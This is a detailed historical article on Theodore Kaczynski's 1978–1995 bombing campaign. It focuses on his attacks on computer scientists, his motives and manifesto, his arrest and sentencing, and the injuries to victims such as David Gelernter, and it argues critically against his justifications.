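# The Unabomber's attacks on computer scientists and technologists, 1978–1995

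## Who the Unabomber was and how he chose his targets

Theodore John Kaczynski (1942–2023), known as the Unabomber, was an American mathematician who planted or mailed sixteen bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. By his own account he wanted to help bring down modern technological society, and he attacked people who worked with computers more often than people in any other field. The press took his nickname from UNABOM, the FBI's name for the case. *Insight into the Unabomber Case from the Files of its Lead Prosecutor* (Dwyre, 2023) gives the full form as "University and Airline Bomber". Kaczynski signed bombs and letters "FC", for "Freedom Club", and wrote as "we", though the club had "a membership of one", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested, One of the Longest Manhunts in FBI History Was Finally Over*.

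Kaczynski grew up in and around Chicago, entered Harvard at sixteen and earned a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Michigan in 1967, with a prize-winning dissertation in complex analysis. That autumn he became an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He resigned in June 1969 without giving a reason. In 1971 he moved to a cabin he had built outside Lincoln, Montana. The cabin had no electricity or running water, and he lived on odd jobs and money from his family. He began sabotaging building and logging near the cabin in 1975 and carried out his first bombing in May 1978.

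### The sixteen bombs

| Date | Place | Intended target | Field | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 1978 | Northwestern University, Illinois | Buckley Crist, materials engineer | University engineering | Police officer slightly hurt |
| 9 May 1979 | Northwestern University | No named person | University | Graduate student slightly hurt |
| 15 Nov 1979 | American Airlines flight from Chicago | The airliner | Aviation | Twelve passengers suffered from smoke |
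| 10 June 1980 | Lake Forest, Illinois | Percy Wood, president of United Airlines | Aviation | Wood badly cut and burned |
| 8 Oct 1981 | University of Utah, business school | No named person | Computing (doubtful) | None |
| 5 May 1982 | Vanderbilt University, Tennessee | Patrick Fischer, computer scientist | Computing | Secretary badly hurt |
| 2 July 1982 | Berkeley | No named person | Electrical engineering and computing | Professor badly hurt |
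| 15 May 1985 | Berkeley | No named person | Electrical engineering and computing | Graduate student maimed |
| 13 June 1985 | Auburn, Washington | Boeing | Aviation | None |
| 15 Nov 1985 | University of Michigan | James McConnell, psychologist | Psychology | McConnell and an assistant hurt |
| 11 Dec 1985 | Sacramento, California | A computer store | Computing | Hugh Scrutton killed |
| 20 Feb 1987 | Salt Lake City, Utah | A computer store | Computing | Gary Wright badly hurt |
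| 22 June 1993 | Tiburon, California | Charles Epstein, geneticist | Genetics | Epstein maimed |
| 24 June 1993 | Yale University, Connecticut | David Gelernter, computer scientist | Computing | Gelernter maimed |
| 10 Dec 1994 | North Caldwell, New Jersey | Thomas Mosser, advertising executive | Public relations | Mosser killed |
| 24 Apr 1995 | Sacramento | William Dennison, timber lobbyist | Timber | Gilbert Murray killed |

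Kaczynski aimed seven of the sixteen bombs at computing and electrical engineering, three at aviation, two at Northwestern University, and one each at psychology, genetics, public relations and timber. Each bomb's category is based on the work of the person or business he meant to hit, even if someone else opened the package. The Vanderbilt bomb therefore counts as an attack on a computer scientist, although it injured his secretary. If Kaczynski left a bomb in a building without addressing it to anyone, its category is based on the people who used the building.

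Three of the bombs included under that rule are open to argument. The case for the Utah bomb is the weakest, because it was left in a business-school building, a bomb squad disarmed it, and Kaczynski never publicly said whom he had wanted to hurt. The two Berkeley bombs went off in a building shared by electrical engineers and computer scientists. Under the narrowest definition of computing, which would exclude all three, there would still be four bombs, one more than for aviation.

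The number of injured also depends on the counting rule. More than half of the 23 injured are airline passengers who breathed smoke. In the appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Theodore John Kaczynski*, Judge Pamela Ann Rymer (2001) gives only nine injured, which is too low even without the passengers.

Investigators concluded that Kaczynski had found most of his victims' names by reading in libraries, and he seems to have taken some from *Live Wild or Die*, a radical environmentalist paper. His information was sometimes poor. Dennison had already retired when the package addressed to him arrived and killed his successor, Murray. Kaczynski said he had killed Mosser because Mosser's firm had repaired Exxon's reputation after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but the claim about the firm was apparently wrong. Money also constrained him. The Los Angeles Times article *Kaczynski's Cabin Was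 Lab for Bombs, Prosecutors Say* (1997) quotes journal passages in which he complained about spending nearly $300 on travel, a motel and a disguise for the failed Utah attempt, and about the cost of his 1982 trip to Berkeley.

### The manifesto and the April 1995 letter

Kaczynski set out the thinking behind the campaign in *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), an essay of about 35,000 words usually called the manifesto. It opens by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences a disaster for the human race. Kaczynski argued that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach a fair share of them, which he called the "power process". Getting food and shelter used to supply such goals. Industrial society has made survival easy, so people fill the gap with "surrogate activities" such as sport, activism and scientific research, which in his view never satisfy them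 for long. He also argued that a complex technological system can only work if it regulates behaviour closely, so no reform can remove the loss of freedom that comes with it. He concluded that opponents of the system must bring all of it down.

Kaczynski explained how that conclusion led him to particular people in a letter that reached The New York Times on 24 April 1995. Writing as FC, he said that the group was targeting scientists and engineers, "especially in critical fields like computers and genetics", according to the text on UpCounsel, a legal-services website. He said he did not want to hurt professors of archaeology, history or literature. He counted some applied psychology, such as behaviour modification, as technical, which would cover McConnell. He called the Utah bomb a "botched operation" but would not explain what went wrong, for fear of helping the FBI. According to an abstract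 in the NCJRS, the US government's library of criminal-justice documents, his larger purpose was to make industrial society unstable, spread anti-industrial ideas and encourage others who wanted to get rid of the system.

The letter matches the table fairly well for the universities, since every academic he is known to have singled out worked in a technical or scientific field. It fits the other targets less well. Scrutton and Wright worked in computer shops and were not scientists, and the passengers on the commercial flight were ordinary members of the public. Kaczynski later wrote that he was glad that bomb had failed, because it was too indiscriminate. He also had a reason to make his choice of targets look more consistent than it was. In the same letter he was asking respectable newspapers and magazines to print his essay, and a campaign against "critical fields" sounded more principled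 than one that had burned a secretary and nearly brought down an airliner.

### Revenge or ideology

In late April 1998, after a plea agreement had settled the sentence, prosecutors filed a memorandum that quoted Kaczynski's journals at length to argue that his cause was a cover. Their best-known evidence was an entry of 6 April 1971, seven years before the first bomb, in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and said he did not expect to accomplish anything. The Deseret News article *Kaczynski Faces Term as Revenge Slayer* contrasted such passages with the manifesto and described a killer who "cared little for the outside world". At the sentencing on 4 May, Kaczynski told the court that the memorandum contained false and misleading statements and that the government hoped to discredit his views by discrediting him. He left the details for a later reply, the Los Angeles Times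 reported in *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* (1998).

The 1971 entry goes beyond revenge, however. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), which draws on archive copies of the papers from the cabin, discusses more of it. Kaczynski went on to write that he would like revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment", along with communists and others who threatened freedom, but that since this was impossible he would have to settle for a little. He predicted that people would deny that he hated what was happening to freedom, and wrote that they would be wrong. Prosecutors quoted the entry accurately and printed these lines in the same memorandum, but their conclusion holds only if the reader ignores them.

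Kaczynski traced his wish to kill to 1966, when as a graduate student he saw a psychiatrist but hid his real reason for coming. Afterwards, in a rage, he thought about killing the psychiatrist and other people he hated. *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1997) reports a journal entry in which he announced that he meant to start killing people and guessed that the press would make him out to be "a sickie". The journals also contradict his claim after his arrest that he turned to revenge in the summer of 1983, when he found a new road through his favourite stretch of wild country. By then he had already planted or mailed seven bombs.

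The evidence does not require a choice between personal and ideological motives, and the prosecutors had not always made one. In June 1997 they told the court that Kaczynski despised anyone who disturbed his solitude and also hated parts of modern technological society. Kaczynski saw no conflict between the two, writing in May 1985 that anyone who takes great risks over social issues has some powerful personal motive, even if that person believes otherwise. Fleming concludes that the motives are "not mutually exclusive". Kaczynski's psychology may explain why he became violent, but his ideology is needed to explain why he sent bombs to scientists and executives rather than to people against whom he held personal grudges.

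The list of bombs mostly supports Fleming. If Kaczynski had been settling private scores, he would have gone after the psychiatrist, former colleagues or his neighbours in Montana. He did attack both universities where he had spent his early career, Berkeley twice and Michigan once, so old resentments may have helped him pick places. But ideology doesn't explain all his choices either. In one journal entry he wrote that he would like to kill a scientist, a big businessman, a government official and a communist, yet he never sent a bomb to a government official or a communist. In some cases, which targets he could find in a library and afford to reach probably mattered as much as doctrine.

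Whether Kaczynski cared about nature at all is also disputed. Prosecutors quoted a 1978 entry in which he mocked "nature-worshipers" and said he was happy to litter in woods he had no use for. The writers Kirkpatrick Sale and Alston Chase likewise saw the manifesto's environmental passages as decoration. Fleming answers that Kaczynski was writing about wildness as early as 1969, in a letter to The Wilderness Society, and that he valued wild land as a place to live free of control, whether or not it was clean. On this reading, opposing technology mattered more to him than defending nature. His choice of targets fits this, since only one of his sixteen bombs, the last, went to the timber industry. In an undated essay addressed to Earth First!, a group known for sabotaging logging, he urged its members to "get out of the woods." He asked them to give at least half of their journal to subjects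 such as genetic engineering, computer technology and propaganda, and he had bombed people in or close to all three fields.

Kaczynski's lawyers offered a third explanation, mental illness. A court-appointed psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia but found him competent to stand trial. Fleming finds little sign of psychosis or delusion in the record, but notes that Kaczynski asked a Montana clinic for help with depression, anxiety and insomnia several times between 1988 and 1993. The law professor Michael Mello called him "a chillingly sane bomber". Mello was not neutral, since he had been Kaczynski's informal, unpaid adviser until June 1999, but the prosecution also considered Kaczynski sane.

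Kaczynski gave another reason in the manifesto, writing that "we had to kill some people" to get the message before the public with any chance of a lasting impression (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2001). This is hard to believe as an account of the whole campaign, because he had already sent all sixteen bombs by April 1995, when he first offered to stop bombing in exchange for publication.

### Publication, arrest and sentence

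He made that offer in the April letter. The Washington Post (1995) reported that FC promised to "permanently desist from terrorist activities" if a widely read periodical printed a long manuscript, and threatened to start on its next bomb if the answer was unsatisfactory. The letter arrived shortly before the package that killed Murray went off. In June Kaczynski sent the manuscript to The New York Times and The Washington Post and gave them three months to publish it. He now promised to stop killing but left open the possibility of destroying property. When the publisher of *Penthouse* offered to print the essay, Kaczynski replied that if it appeared only there, he would reserve the right to plant one more lethal bomb.

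Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI asked the newspapers to publish the text, partly because they hoped a reader would recognise the author. The Post printed it in full on 19 September 1995 with the Times's agreement, as The New York Times reported in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (1995).

David Kaczynski, the bomber's younger brother, doubted his wife's suspicions until he read the manifesto and found phrases he knew from old family letters. In February 1996 David's lawyer gave the FBI an essay that Theodore had written in 1971, and an FBI analyst matched its language to the manifesto. The lead prosecutor, Robert Cleary, later played down the 1971 essay's importance. In lecture notes that Dwyre quotes, he called it "just like 1000s of other leads" and credited police work and forensic analysis with producing the grounds for a search warrant. Both accounts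 can be true, since investigators still had to connect the essay to the bombs, but the arrest came within two months of the family providing it.

Agents arrested Kaczynski at the cabin on 3 April 1996. Inside they found a live bomb, what appeared to be the original typescript of the manifesto and about 40,000 pages of journals, in which he had recorded his attacks. Cleary called a foot-high stack of these papers "the backbone of the government's case", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Diary Says, 'I Sent Bomb,' U.S. Claims*.

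Prosecutors charged him with only five of the sixteen bombings. The Justice Department's *Theodore Kaczynski Indicted in Sacramento* (1996) lists the four that killed Scrutton and Murray and injured Epstein and Gelernter. A New Jersey grand jury added Mosser's murder in October 1996. Two of the five were attacks on computing. Prosecutors never charged him for the bombs at Utah, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Salt Lake City, but he admitted to all sixteen bombings in his plea agreement.

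Kaczynski's case never went to trial. The government sought the death penalty, and his lawyers planned to save him by presenting evidence of mental illness. He said he could not endure that defense and asked to represent himself. On 22 January 1998 Judge Garland Burrell refused, ruling that the request came too late and was a delaying tactic. Kaczynski pleaded guilty the same day to avoid the death penalty. On 4 May Burrell sentenced him to four consecutive life terms plus 30 years and ordered him to pay his victims $15,026,000.

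Kaczynski later argued that the threat of that defence had forced him to plead guilty. Cleary wrote privately that Kaczynski had done a "pretty compelling job" of showing that his lawyers had abandoned him and lied to him. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the plea in February 2001, with one of three judges dissenting. Kaczynski spent more than twenty years in a high-security prison in Colorado and moved to a federal prison hospital in North Carolina after a cancer diagnosis. He killed himself there on 10 June 2023, aged 81.

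## The bombs aimed at computing, from Utah to Yale

The seven bombs that Kaczynski aimed at computing killed one person and injured five. He mailed two to computer scientists and left the other five in university buildings and outside shops, where anyone might pick them up.

### The campus bombs, 1981–1985

On 8 October 1981 a student with a maintenance job found the first of these bombs in Milton Bennion Hall, which housed the University of Utah's business school. A squad from Fort Douglas disarmed it, and nobody was hurt. News reports disagree about where in the building it was. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Links Recent Scholar Bombings to Past Cases* (June 1993) puts it in a classroom. Two later local reports, *U site of Unabomber's only failed bomb* (2009) in the student newspaper, The Daily Utah Chronicle, and KSL's *Unabomber, who died Saturday, attempted 4 bombings with ties to Utah*,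 put it outside a classroom, and a third, from FOX 13, puts it in a hallway. A hallway outside a classroom is probably right, though the local reporters may have been relying on one another.

The Chronicle also wrote that Kaczynski had tried to blow up a classroom of students, which is a guess. His feelings about the attempt are known only from the annoyance in his journal, which the Los Angeles Times quoted: "And then the thing failed to explode. Damn." The FBI suspected a former student. Agents spoke three times to Harold Bauman, who taught the history of science at Utah, in case the bomber had sat in one of his classes, but Bauman could not help them.

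Kaczynski posted his next bomb from Provo, Utah, to Patrick Fischer, a theorist who had helped found the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. He addressed it to Pennsylvania State University, but Fischer had left two years earlier to run the computer science department at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, and the parcel was forwarded to him there. According to Crime Library's *Ted Kaczynski*, Fischer was teaching in Puerto Rico when it arrived. His secretary, Janet Smith, opened it on 5 May 1982.

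The explosion injured Smith's face and arms, and she needed surgery and three weeks in hospital. Brogle's *Who Were The Victims Of Unabomber Ted Kaczynski's Acts Of Terror?* quotes Fischer as saying in 1996 that she had made a full recovery but would "just as soon forget about it". Fischer never found out why Kaczynski had picked him. Fischer's father had taught at the University of Michigan while Kaczynski was a graduate student there, but Fischer said he had never met Kaczynski. He guessed that he had offended Kaczynski by moving from pure mathematics, Kaczynski's subject, into theoretical computer science.

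Two months later Kaczynski left a bomb in a fourth-floor coffee room in Cory Hall at Berkeley. Diogenes Angelakos, an engineering professor and an authority on microwaves, found it at 7:47 a.m. on 2 July 1982. He assumed that a contractor working in the building had left it behind. The blast damaged the tendons of his right hand. *Accidentally in the Path of Package Bomber, 23 Lives Are Indelibly Changed* (Gross, 1993) reported that even after surgery he could not cook, clean or change the sheets for his wife, who was ill with cancer. She died a month after the attack. Angelakos never fully recovered use of the hand, but he kept working, and in 1993, at 74, he came out of retirement to serve as acting director of Berkeley's Electronics Research Laboratory. He died in 1997.

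Police found a scrap of paper in the debris that read "Wu -- It works! I told you it would. R.V." The commander of the campus bomb squad told Gross that investigators had spent 1,000 hours on those words, consulting code experts and members of the English department. The note was one of the false clues that Kaczynski liked to plant.

Almost three years later he left another bomb in Cory Hall, on a table in a computer room, where it sat for several days. On 15 May 1985 John Hauser grew curious and opened it. Hauser was an Air Force captain and pilot who was studying for a master's degree in engineering and hoped to become an astronaut. Angelakos was among the first to reach him, and tied a makeshift tourniquet around his arm.

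Sources differ on Hauser's injuries. Gross quotes police reports that the explosion took off all the fingers and the thumb of his right hand, and adds that it shredded his biceps. Brogle writes that he lost four fingers and had an artery severed, and other accounts add a partial loss of sight in his left eye. The police reports deserve more weight on the hand because officers wrote them closer to the event, but Gross elsewhere mentions only the fingers. The injuries ended his flying career, and the Air Force discharged him on medical grounds. He told Gross that people offer sympathy for a while, but eventually you have to "pick up, set a course and find something interesting to do." He taught himself to write with his left hand, finished the degree a year late and won a fellowship at Berkeley. By 1993 he was a professor at the University of Colorado at Boulder.

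### The computer shops and the letter to the *Examiner*

Hugh Scrutton was the first person Kaczynski killed. He was a 38-year-old from Sacramento who had recently opened a computer rental business there, RenTech. Around noon on 11 December 1985, he left by the back door for an appointment and bent down to an object in the car park. Prosecutors believed he was trying to clear away something that might hurt others. In their 1998 sentencing memorandum, they wrote that he had travelled the world, climbed mountains and studied languages, and that friends remembered him as "fair and kind" in business. *The Non-Trial of the Century* (Mello, 2000) reprints part of the memorandum.

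Detectives wondered for years whether Kaczynski had meant the bomb for someone at California State University, less than a mile away. A second attack on a computer shop fourteen months later makes that unlikely. The detectives checked Scrutton's customer lists, airline reservations and absentee ballots, and travelled to Texas and Colorado to interview suspects, without result.

Kaczynski often called his bombings experiments, and he wrote up Scrutton's death as "Experiment 97". According to Brogle, he judged the result "excellent", called it a "humane way to eliminate somebody" and supposed that the victim "probably never felt a thing". But witnesses told Gross that Scrutton cried out "Oh my God, help me". An employee of a nearby software shop and a customer who had been a medic in Vietnam tried to revive him, but he died about half an hour after the explosion.

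Later that month, by his own account, Kaczynski wrote to the *San Francisco Examiner* to claim responsibility for his earlier bombings. He began with the attack on Hauser, which he credited to "a terrorist group called Freedom Club", and went on to those on Angelakos, Fischer's secretary and the Utah business school. Then he explained why he had gone after universities. "We have nothing against academics as such," he wrote, in *The Communiques of Freedom Club*, a collection of his letters. He said he could have attacked businessmen or corporate scientists instead, but that academics were "easy targets" because strangers can walk into college buildings unchallenged and professors are less wary of their post than business people.

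It is doubtful that anyone at the *Examiner* ever saw the 1985 letter. Kaczynski noted by hand on the surviving copy that he had mailed it, but the paper did not print it. In the summer of 1995, he complained about the paper's silence in a letter to *Penthouse*. Deseret News' *S.F. newspaper denies getting letter in '85 from Unabomber* reported that past and present editors denied receiving it and that the FBI could not verify that it had existed. Kaczynski doubted that the letter had gone astray, because the *Examiner* ran the first article connecting his bombs in late December 1985. But investigators had seen the connection after the airliner bombing of 1979, so a reporter could have learned of it from them. When Kaczynski wrote to The New York Times as "FC" in June 1993, an official of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms said that this was the first time anyone had claimed responsibility,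 the Los Angeles Times reported. If the 1985 letter reached the *Examiner*, nobody there seems to have passed it on, and investigators went another seven and a half years without the name of the "group".

In the 1985 letter, Kaczynski also called Cory Hall "the computer science building", said the 1985 bomb had damaged a computer lab, and described Fischer as a "computer expert". This strengthens the case for counting both Berkeley bombs as attacks on computing. The letter gives less support for counting the Utah bomb, which he only listed beside the others. He gave convenience as his main reason for choosing campuses, which is harder to reconcile with his letter of April 1995, where he presented his targets as a matter of principle. He called academics easy targets just after killing a man who rented out computers.

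The other shop was CAAMS, a computer sales and service business in Salt Lake City. On the morning of 20 February 1987, employees watched a man put something down in the car park behind it. Before anyone went to look, Gary Wright, who was 26, arrived and picked it up. Press reports during the investigation call Wright an employee, while KSL and other later sources call him the owner. The blast threw him about 22 feet and severely damaged the nerves in his left arm, and he needed a dozen operations. At the sentencing in 1998, he was still finding shrapnel in his skin. He told the court that he would not let hatred consume him, but that Kaczynski "stole my ability to fully trust in the people around me", the Los Angeles Times reported. David Kaczynski had contacted him to apologise for the family, and the two men became friends and later travelled the country speaking about forgiveness.

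A police artist used a witness's description to draw the man seen in the car park, who wore a hood and sunglasses. Kaczynski then stopped his attacks for six years. Some federal officials thought the sighting had frightened him off, and by 1993 investigators generally presumed he had died, gone to prison for something else or given up. When he started again, he sent all his bombs by post rather than leaving any in person.

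### David Gelernter

Kaczynski resumed his attacks with two bombs postmarked in Sacramento. The first maimed the geneticist Charles Epstein in his kitchen in Tiburon, near San Francisco, on 22 June 1993. The second went to David Gelernter, a 38-year-old associate professor at Yale. Gelernter worked on parallel computing, which splits one large job among many processors, and was known for the programming language Linda, which let ordinary desktop machines together do the work of a supercomputer.

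David Gelernter described the attack in a C-SPAN interview, *Drawing Life* (1997). He had been away for a few days and reached his office a little after eight on the morning of 24 June to find a pile of post. One parcel looked like a doctoral dissertation, which students were always sending him. It blew up as he opened it. He first thought that New Haven was under attack and that bombs were going off all over the campus. It did not occur to him that anyone would single him out, since he was not, he said, in a "murder prone line of work."

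Then he noticed how badly he was bleeding. He could not see out of his right eye. He went down the corridor to ask a graduate student who kept early hours to call the police, but the student's office was dark, so he walked to the university clinic instead of waiting for help. The route included five flights of stairs, a car park and a short slope across the street. He called getting there without collapsing "triumph number one for the day." The Yale Daily News reported that clinic staff could find no blood pressure, and that doctors later told him he would probably have bled to death if he had stayed where he was.

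Gelernter believed that the building was empty, but Eugene Sorets, a researcher on the second floor, heard what sounded like a heavy metal object falling, then groaning, and saw Gelernter running across the street. Sorets found Gelernter's bloody shirt on the stairs. Brownstein and Thomas (1993), in *2nd Scientist Hurt in Blast Linked to Serial Bomber*, add that Gelernter fended off bystanders on the way, shouting "Leave me alone!" They also report that later that day, after the news had gone out on the radio, someone called the hospital where Gelernter's brother Joel, a Yale geneticist, worked and told him, "You are next."

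The bomb wounded Gelernter's abdomen, chest, face and hands. He was still on a respirator the day after surgery. He stayed in hospital for a little over six weeks and often returned for shorter stays over the next year or more. He told an interviewer that he had had about ten operations, but he was not certain of the number. His wife spent nearly all her time at the hospital while relatives looked after the couple's sons, who were three and six.

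Later writers have often described Gelernter's lasting injuries as worse than he did. Brogle writes that he lost his right hand, some others write that he lost the sight in one eye, and the Yale Daily News reported in 2007, fourteen years after the attack, that he did not have the use of the hand. In 1997 Gelernter told C-SPAN that he had "some use of some of it" and that surgeons had partly repaired the eye. He wore a glove on the hand almost all the time and took it off to type. His own account is the most reliable for his condition then, though the hand may have got worse afterwards. In the 2007 article, he told the Yale Daily News that he still tired easily and felt pain every day, though nothing disabling.

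He worried less about his computer work than about painting, which he had always done with his right hand. For a time he thought he would never paint again, but then he found he could do it with his left. He painted both pictures on the jacket of his book about the attack.

### Stated targets and actual victims

Kaczynski did not tell Gelernter why he had chosen him until April 1995. In his letter to The New York Times that month, reprinted in *Unabomber Propagating Anti-Industrial Ideas*, he called his targets "specialists in technical fields". Of the six people hurt or killed by the bombs aimed at computing, only Gelernter was both a computer scientist and Kaczynski's intended target.

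Angelakos was a distinguished engineer and Hauser was training to be an engineer, so a defender of Kaczynski's aim could count them too. Kaczynski presumably expected someone like them to open a bomb left in Cory Hall, but he took no steps to make sure of it, and students, cleaners and visitors used the same rooms. Janet Smith, Scrutton and Wright do not fit the description on any reading. Prosecutors made a related point in the sentencing memorandum, quoted by Mello, writing that Kaczynski left many of his bombs in busy places where they "easily could have killed or injured many others".

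The Unabomber hit his intended targets more often once he relied on the mail. Three of his last four bombs injured or killed the person to whom they were addressed. His 1995 letter is therefore a fair description of how he had worked for the previous two years, at least in the case of the two scientists, but a poor description of the 1980s, when most of his victims in computing were people who happened to come across the bombs.

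### Alarm in the computer science departments

The randomness of the bombs was part of what frightened people in the field. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, started graduate school at Berkeley a few months after the attack on Hauser. In *The Terror of the Unabomber*, a 2006 post on the blog Computational Complexity, he recalled that new students were heavily warned at orientation about opening packages. He then more or less forgot about the bomber until 1993. After the attack on Gelernter, the FBI sent alerts to computer science departments across the country, including his own at Chicago, and agents began asking professors about their former students. The Unabomber became the main topic of conversation, and Fortnow and many colleagues were careful with every package until the arrest in April 1996.

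Universities reacted within hours. FBI director William Sessions warned them on the day of the Yale bombing to be alert to anything that arrived by post, at home or at work. Yale's new president, Richard Levin, called an emergency meeting to reassure the faculty, and the campus police helped train mail workers in what to look for. At Epstein's university in San Francisco, the police chief cancelled days off for all 25 of his patrol officers. Berkeley went on heightened alert, and the University of California at Irvine told all its staff in a memo to check with the sender of any package that made them uneasy. Vladimir Rokhlin, a colleague of Gelernter's at Yale, told Brownstein and Thomas that everyone was "worried and irritated" and that he would now be very careful with packages.

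A reader who replied to Fortnow's post, and who had heard Gelernter speak at a workshop in 1991, described the mood as "more like denial than paranoia". People ran a quick mental check on each fat envelope but tried not to believe that they could be targets, because they would have found it hard to work otherwise. Another reader pointed out that a computer science professor was still more likely to be in a car accident than to be attacked. Other readers said that signs about suspicious packages were still up in Berkeley's engineering buildings in 2006, but they disagreed about whether the ones in Cory Hall dated from the Unabomber or from the anthrax letters of 2001.

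## David Gelernter's dispute with his attacker and "Drawing Life"

Gelernter never answered Kaczynski directly. Kaczynski wrote to him once, in April 1995, attacking a book Gelernter had published in 1991, but Gelernter sent the envelope to the FBI unopened. He told Levy (1995), in *The Unabomber and David Gelernter*, that if the bomber had a message for him, "I don't give a damn what it is." Gelernter's memoir *Drawing Life* (1997) is mostly about how Americans responded to the bomber, and hardly about the bomber's case against technology.

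### Linda and *Mirror Worlds*

Gelernter became known for Linda, a parallel programming system he built with a graduate student, Nicholas Carriero. Edge's *David Gelernter* dates it to 1983. Programmers at the time had two ways to split a job among processors. They could give each processor a fixed share, but then some finished early and sat idle, or they could have the processors send one another messages, which made the programs complicated. Linda instead puts all the pieces of the job in a shared area of memory called "tuple space" (a tuple is a small bundle of data). Any free processor takes a piece, works on it and comes back for another until none are left.

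In *Mirror Worlds*, Gelernter predicted that people would use so much computing power to build "mirror worlds", software models of real places or institutions, fed with enough live information to follow them moment by moment. Levy gives the example of a hospital, whose model would hold the duty roster and every patient's history and would alert a nurse if someone forgot to give a patient his medication. Gelernter also expected models of whole cities, through which people would conduct much of their daily business. "The software revolution hasn't begun yet; but it will soon," he wrote, as quoted by Battelle (2012) in *First, Software Eats the World, Then, The Mirror World Emerges*. *Tablet* magazine later credited him with foreseeing the World Wide Web and social media.

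Gelernter is less confident in the epilogue, where two invented professors, a composer and an electrical engineer, talk while walking in the woods north of Yale. Crouch, in *name a living poet*, calls both of them Gelernter's alter egos. The composer fears that people who live through mirror worlds will lose the sensations of real experience, and sums up the future as "Know everything, feel nothing", a line quoted in The American Prospect's *second coming what* (2001). The engineer compares technology to a child running for the fun of it and says "it's the human thing to do." The composer objects, "I'm saying I'm worried and you're saying sorry, I can't help it."

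So Gelernter had put a version of Kaczynski's complaint into his own book two years before the bomb. The engineer gets the last word, so Kaczynski understandably took the engineer's views for the author's. But in these exchanges the engineer mainly defends himself by saying that building things is a joy, and the composer is the one who accuses him of hiding behind inevitability.

Gelernter also expressed doubts about computing outside the book. The philosopher Michael Heim recalled in *Virtual Realism* that about seven months before the attack, Gelernter told him "we are on a social collision course" over computers. Carriero told Levy that Gelernter didn't like computers all that much, because they never lived up to his idea of what they could be. Gelernter distrusted the people building the "information highway", who in his view had read no Keats and knew no history. His publisher later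 advertised him as well known for "his skepticism about computers and his anti-technology musings", and some journalists saw parallels between him and his attacker.

The parallels are limited. Gelernter wanted better-educated people to make better software. In *1939*, his 1995 book about the 1939 New York World's Fair, he looked back fondly on a time when the public thought technology's achievements "heroic", and regretted that people had come to treat technology as an enemy, as Kaczynski thought they should.

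### The letter of April 1995

Kaczynski posted the letter, three others and the package that killed Gilbert Murray on 20 April 1995, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Unabomber Taunts Victim From 1993 Mail Bombing*. One of the other letters was his offer to The New York Times, and two went to Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp, who had shared a 1993 Nobel Prize for their work in genetics. The FBI made the letter to Gelernter public on 26 April and asked him not to comment, but he told Kurtz and Schwartz (1995), in *FBI Releases Letter in 'Unabom' Case*, that *Mirror Worlds* had sold fewer than 20,000 copies.

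The letter, printed in full in Kaczynski (1995), *Text of Letter from Unabomber to Dr. David Gelernter*, begins by taunting Gelernter and blaming him for his own injury. Kaczynski wrote that people with advanced degrees are not as smart as they think, or Gelernter would have known how many people resent what "techno-nerds like you" are doing to the world, and would not have been "dumb enough" to open a strange package.

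He then turned to the epilogue, which he read as claiming that the developments Gelernter described were inevitable and that any college person could learn enough about computers to compete in a world dominated by them. He wrote that the second claim left out everyone without a college education, and that knowing about computers did not enable anyone to prevent invasions of privacy, genetic engineering or the environmental damage that comes with economic growth, all of which computers assist.

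Kaczynski replied that progress in computing is not inevitable in the way that old age and bad weather are, because it happens only through the work of people like Gelernter: "If there were no computer scientists there would be no progress in computer science." He argued that a researcher who excuses his work by calling the outcome inevitable might as well say that theft is inevitable and "therefore we shouldn't blame thieves." He also denied that progress and growth are inevitable at all, and promised to say more about that later.

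Kaczynski is right that computing isn't inevitable in the sense that it will arrive whatever anyone does, because it depends on the decisions of people who could decide otherwise. But a researcher who calls a technology inevitable may mean only that it will arrive without him, because someone else will do the work if he stops. Kaczynski's remark about a world without computer scientists doesn't answer that argument, since it concerns what would happen if all of them stopped.

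Kaczynski's comparison with theft is stronger. There will always be some theft, and no court accepts that as a defence. Still, a thief who stays at home spares a particular householder, whereas a researcher who quits may change nothing if a colleague publishes the same result a year later. A closer comparison is a looter who takes a television from a shop that the crowd will empty anyway. Most people would blame the looter too, so Kaczynski was right that "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse. But they would blame the looter because they already think looting is wrong. Kaczynski needed a separate argument that computing research is wrong, and in the letter he only listed a few harms, without trying to weigh them against any benefits.

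Even if the attacker's argument had succeeded completely, it would not have justified the bomb. If other people would have done Gelernter's work anyway, maiming him could not hold it back. Otherwise, the attack might delay one line of research in a field with thousands of researchers. Gelernter was teaching again by the spring of 1994, and by that August a New Haven company had taken over Linda, with him as a consultant (Schwartz, 1994, *The Pixelated Professor*). Bombs might still slow a field by frightening people out of it, but the computer scientists who later recalled the alarm of those years described being careful with their post, and they kept working. Even if the attack had slowed the field, it would still have been wrong, just as blaming thieves for stealing does not make it permissible to send them bombs.

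The letter is also hard to reconcile with the manifesto. In the letter, Kaczynski held one professor to account for industrial society, which he described in the manifesto as a system that runs on technical necessity and that no individual controls. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since thousands of people can share the blame for maintaining a system that none of them directs, and the manifesto accused scientists of doing research mainly for their own satisfaction. But if the system needs computer scientists, it will train more of them, so the manifesto's own account gives little reason to expect that wounding one researcher would slow anything down.

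### Victims, reporters and the "Mad Genius"

Gelernter started thinking about *Drawing Life* in hospital, where one of his first conscious thoughts was how soon he could get to a word processor. The book is about 160 pages long, and he told C-SPAN he saw it mainly as a dark comedy.

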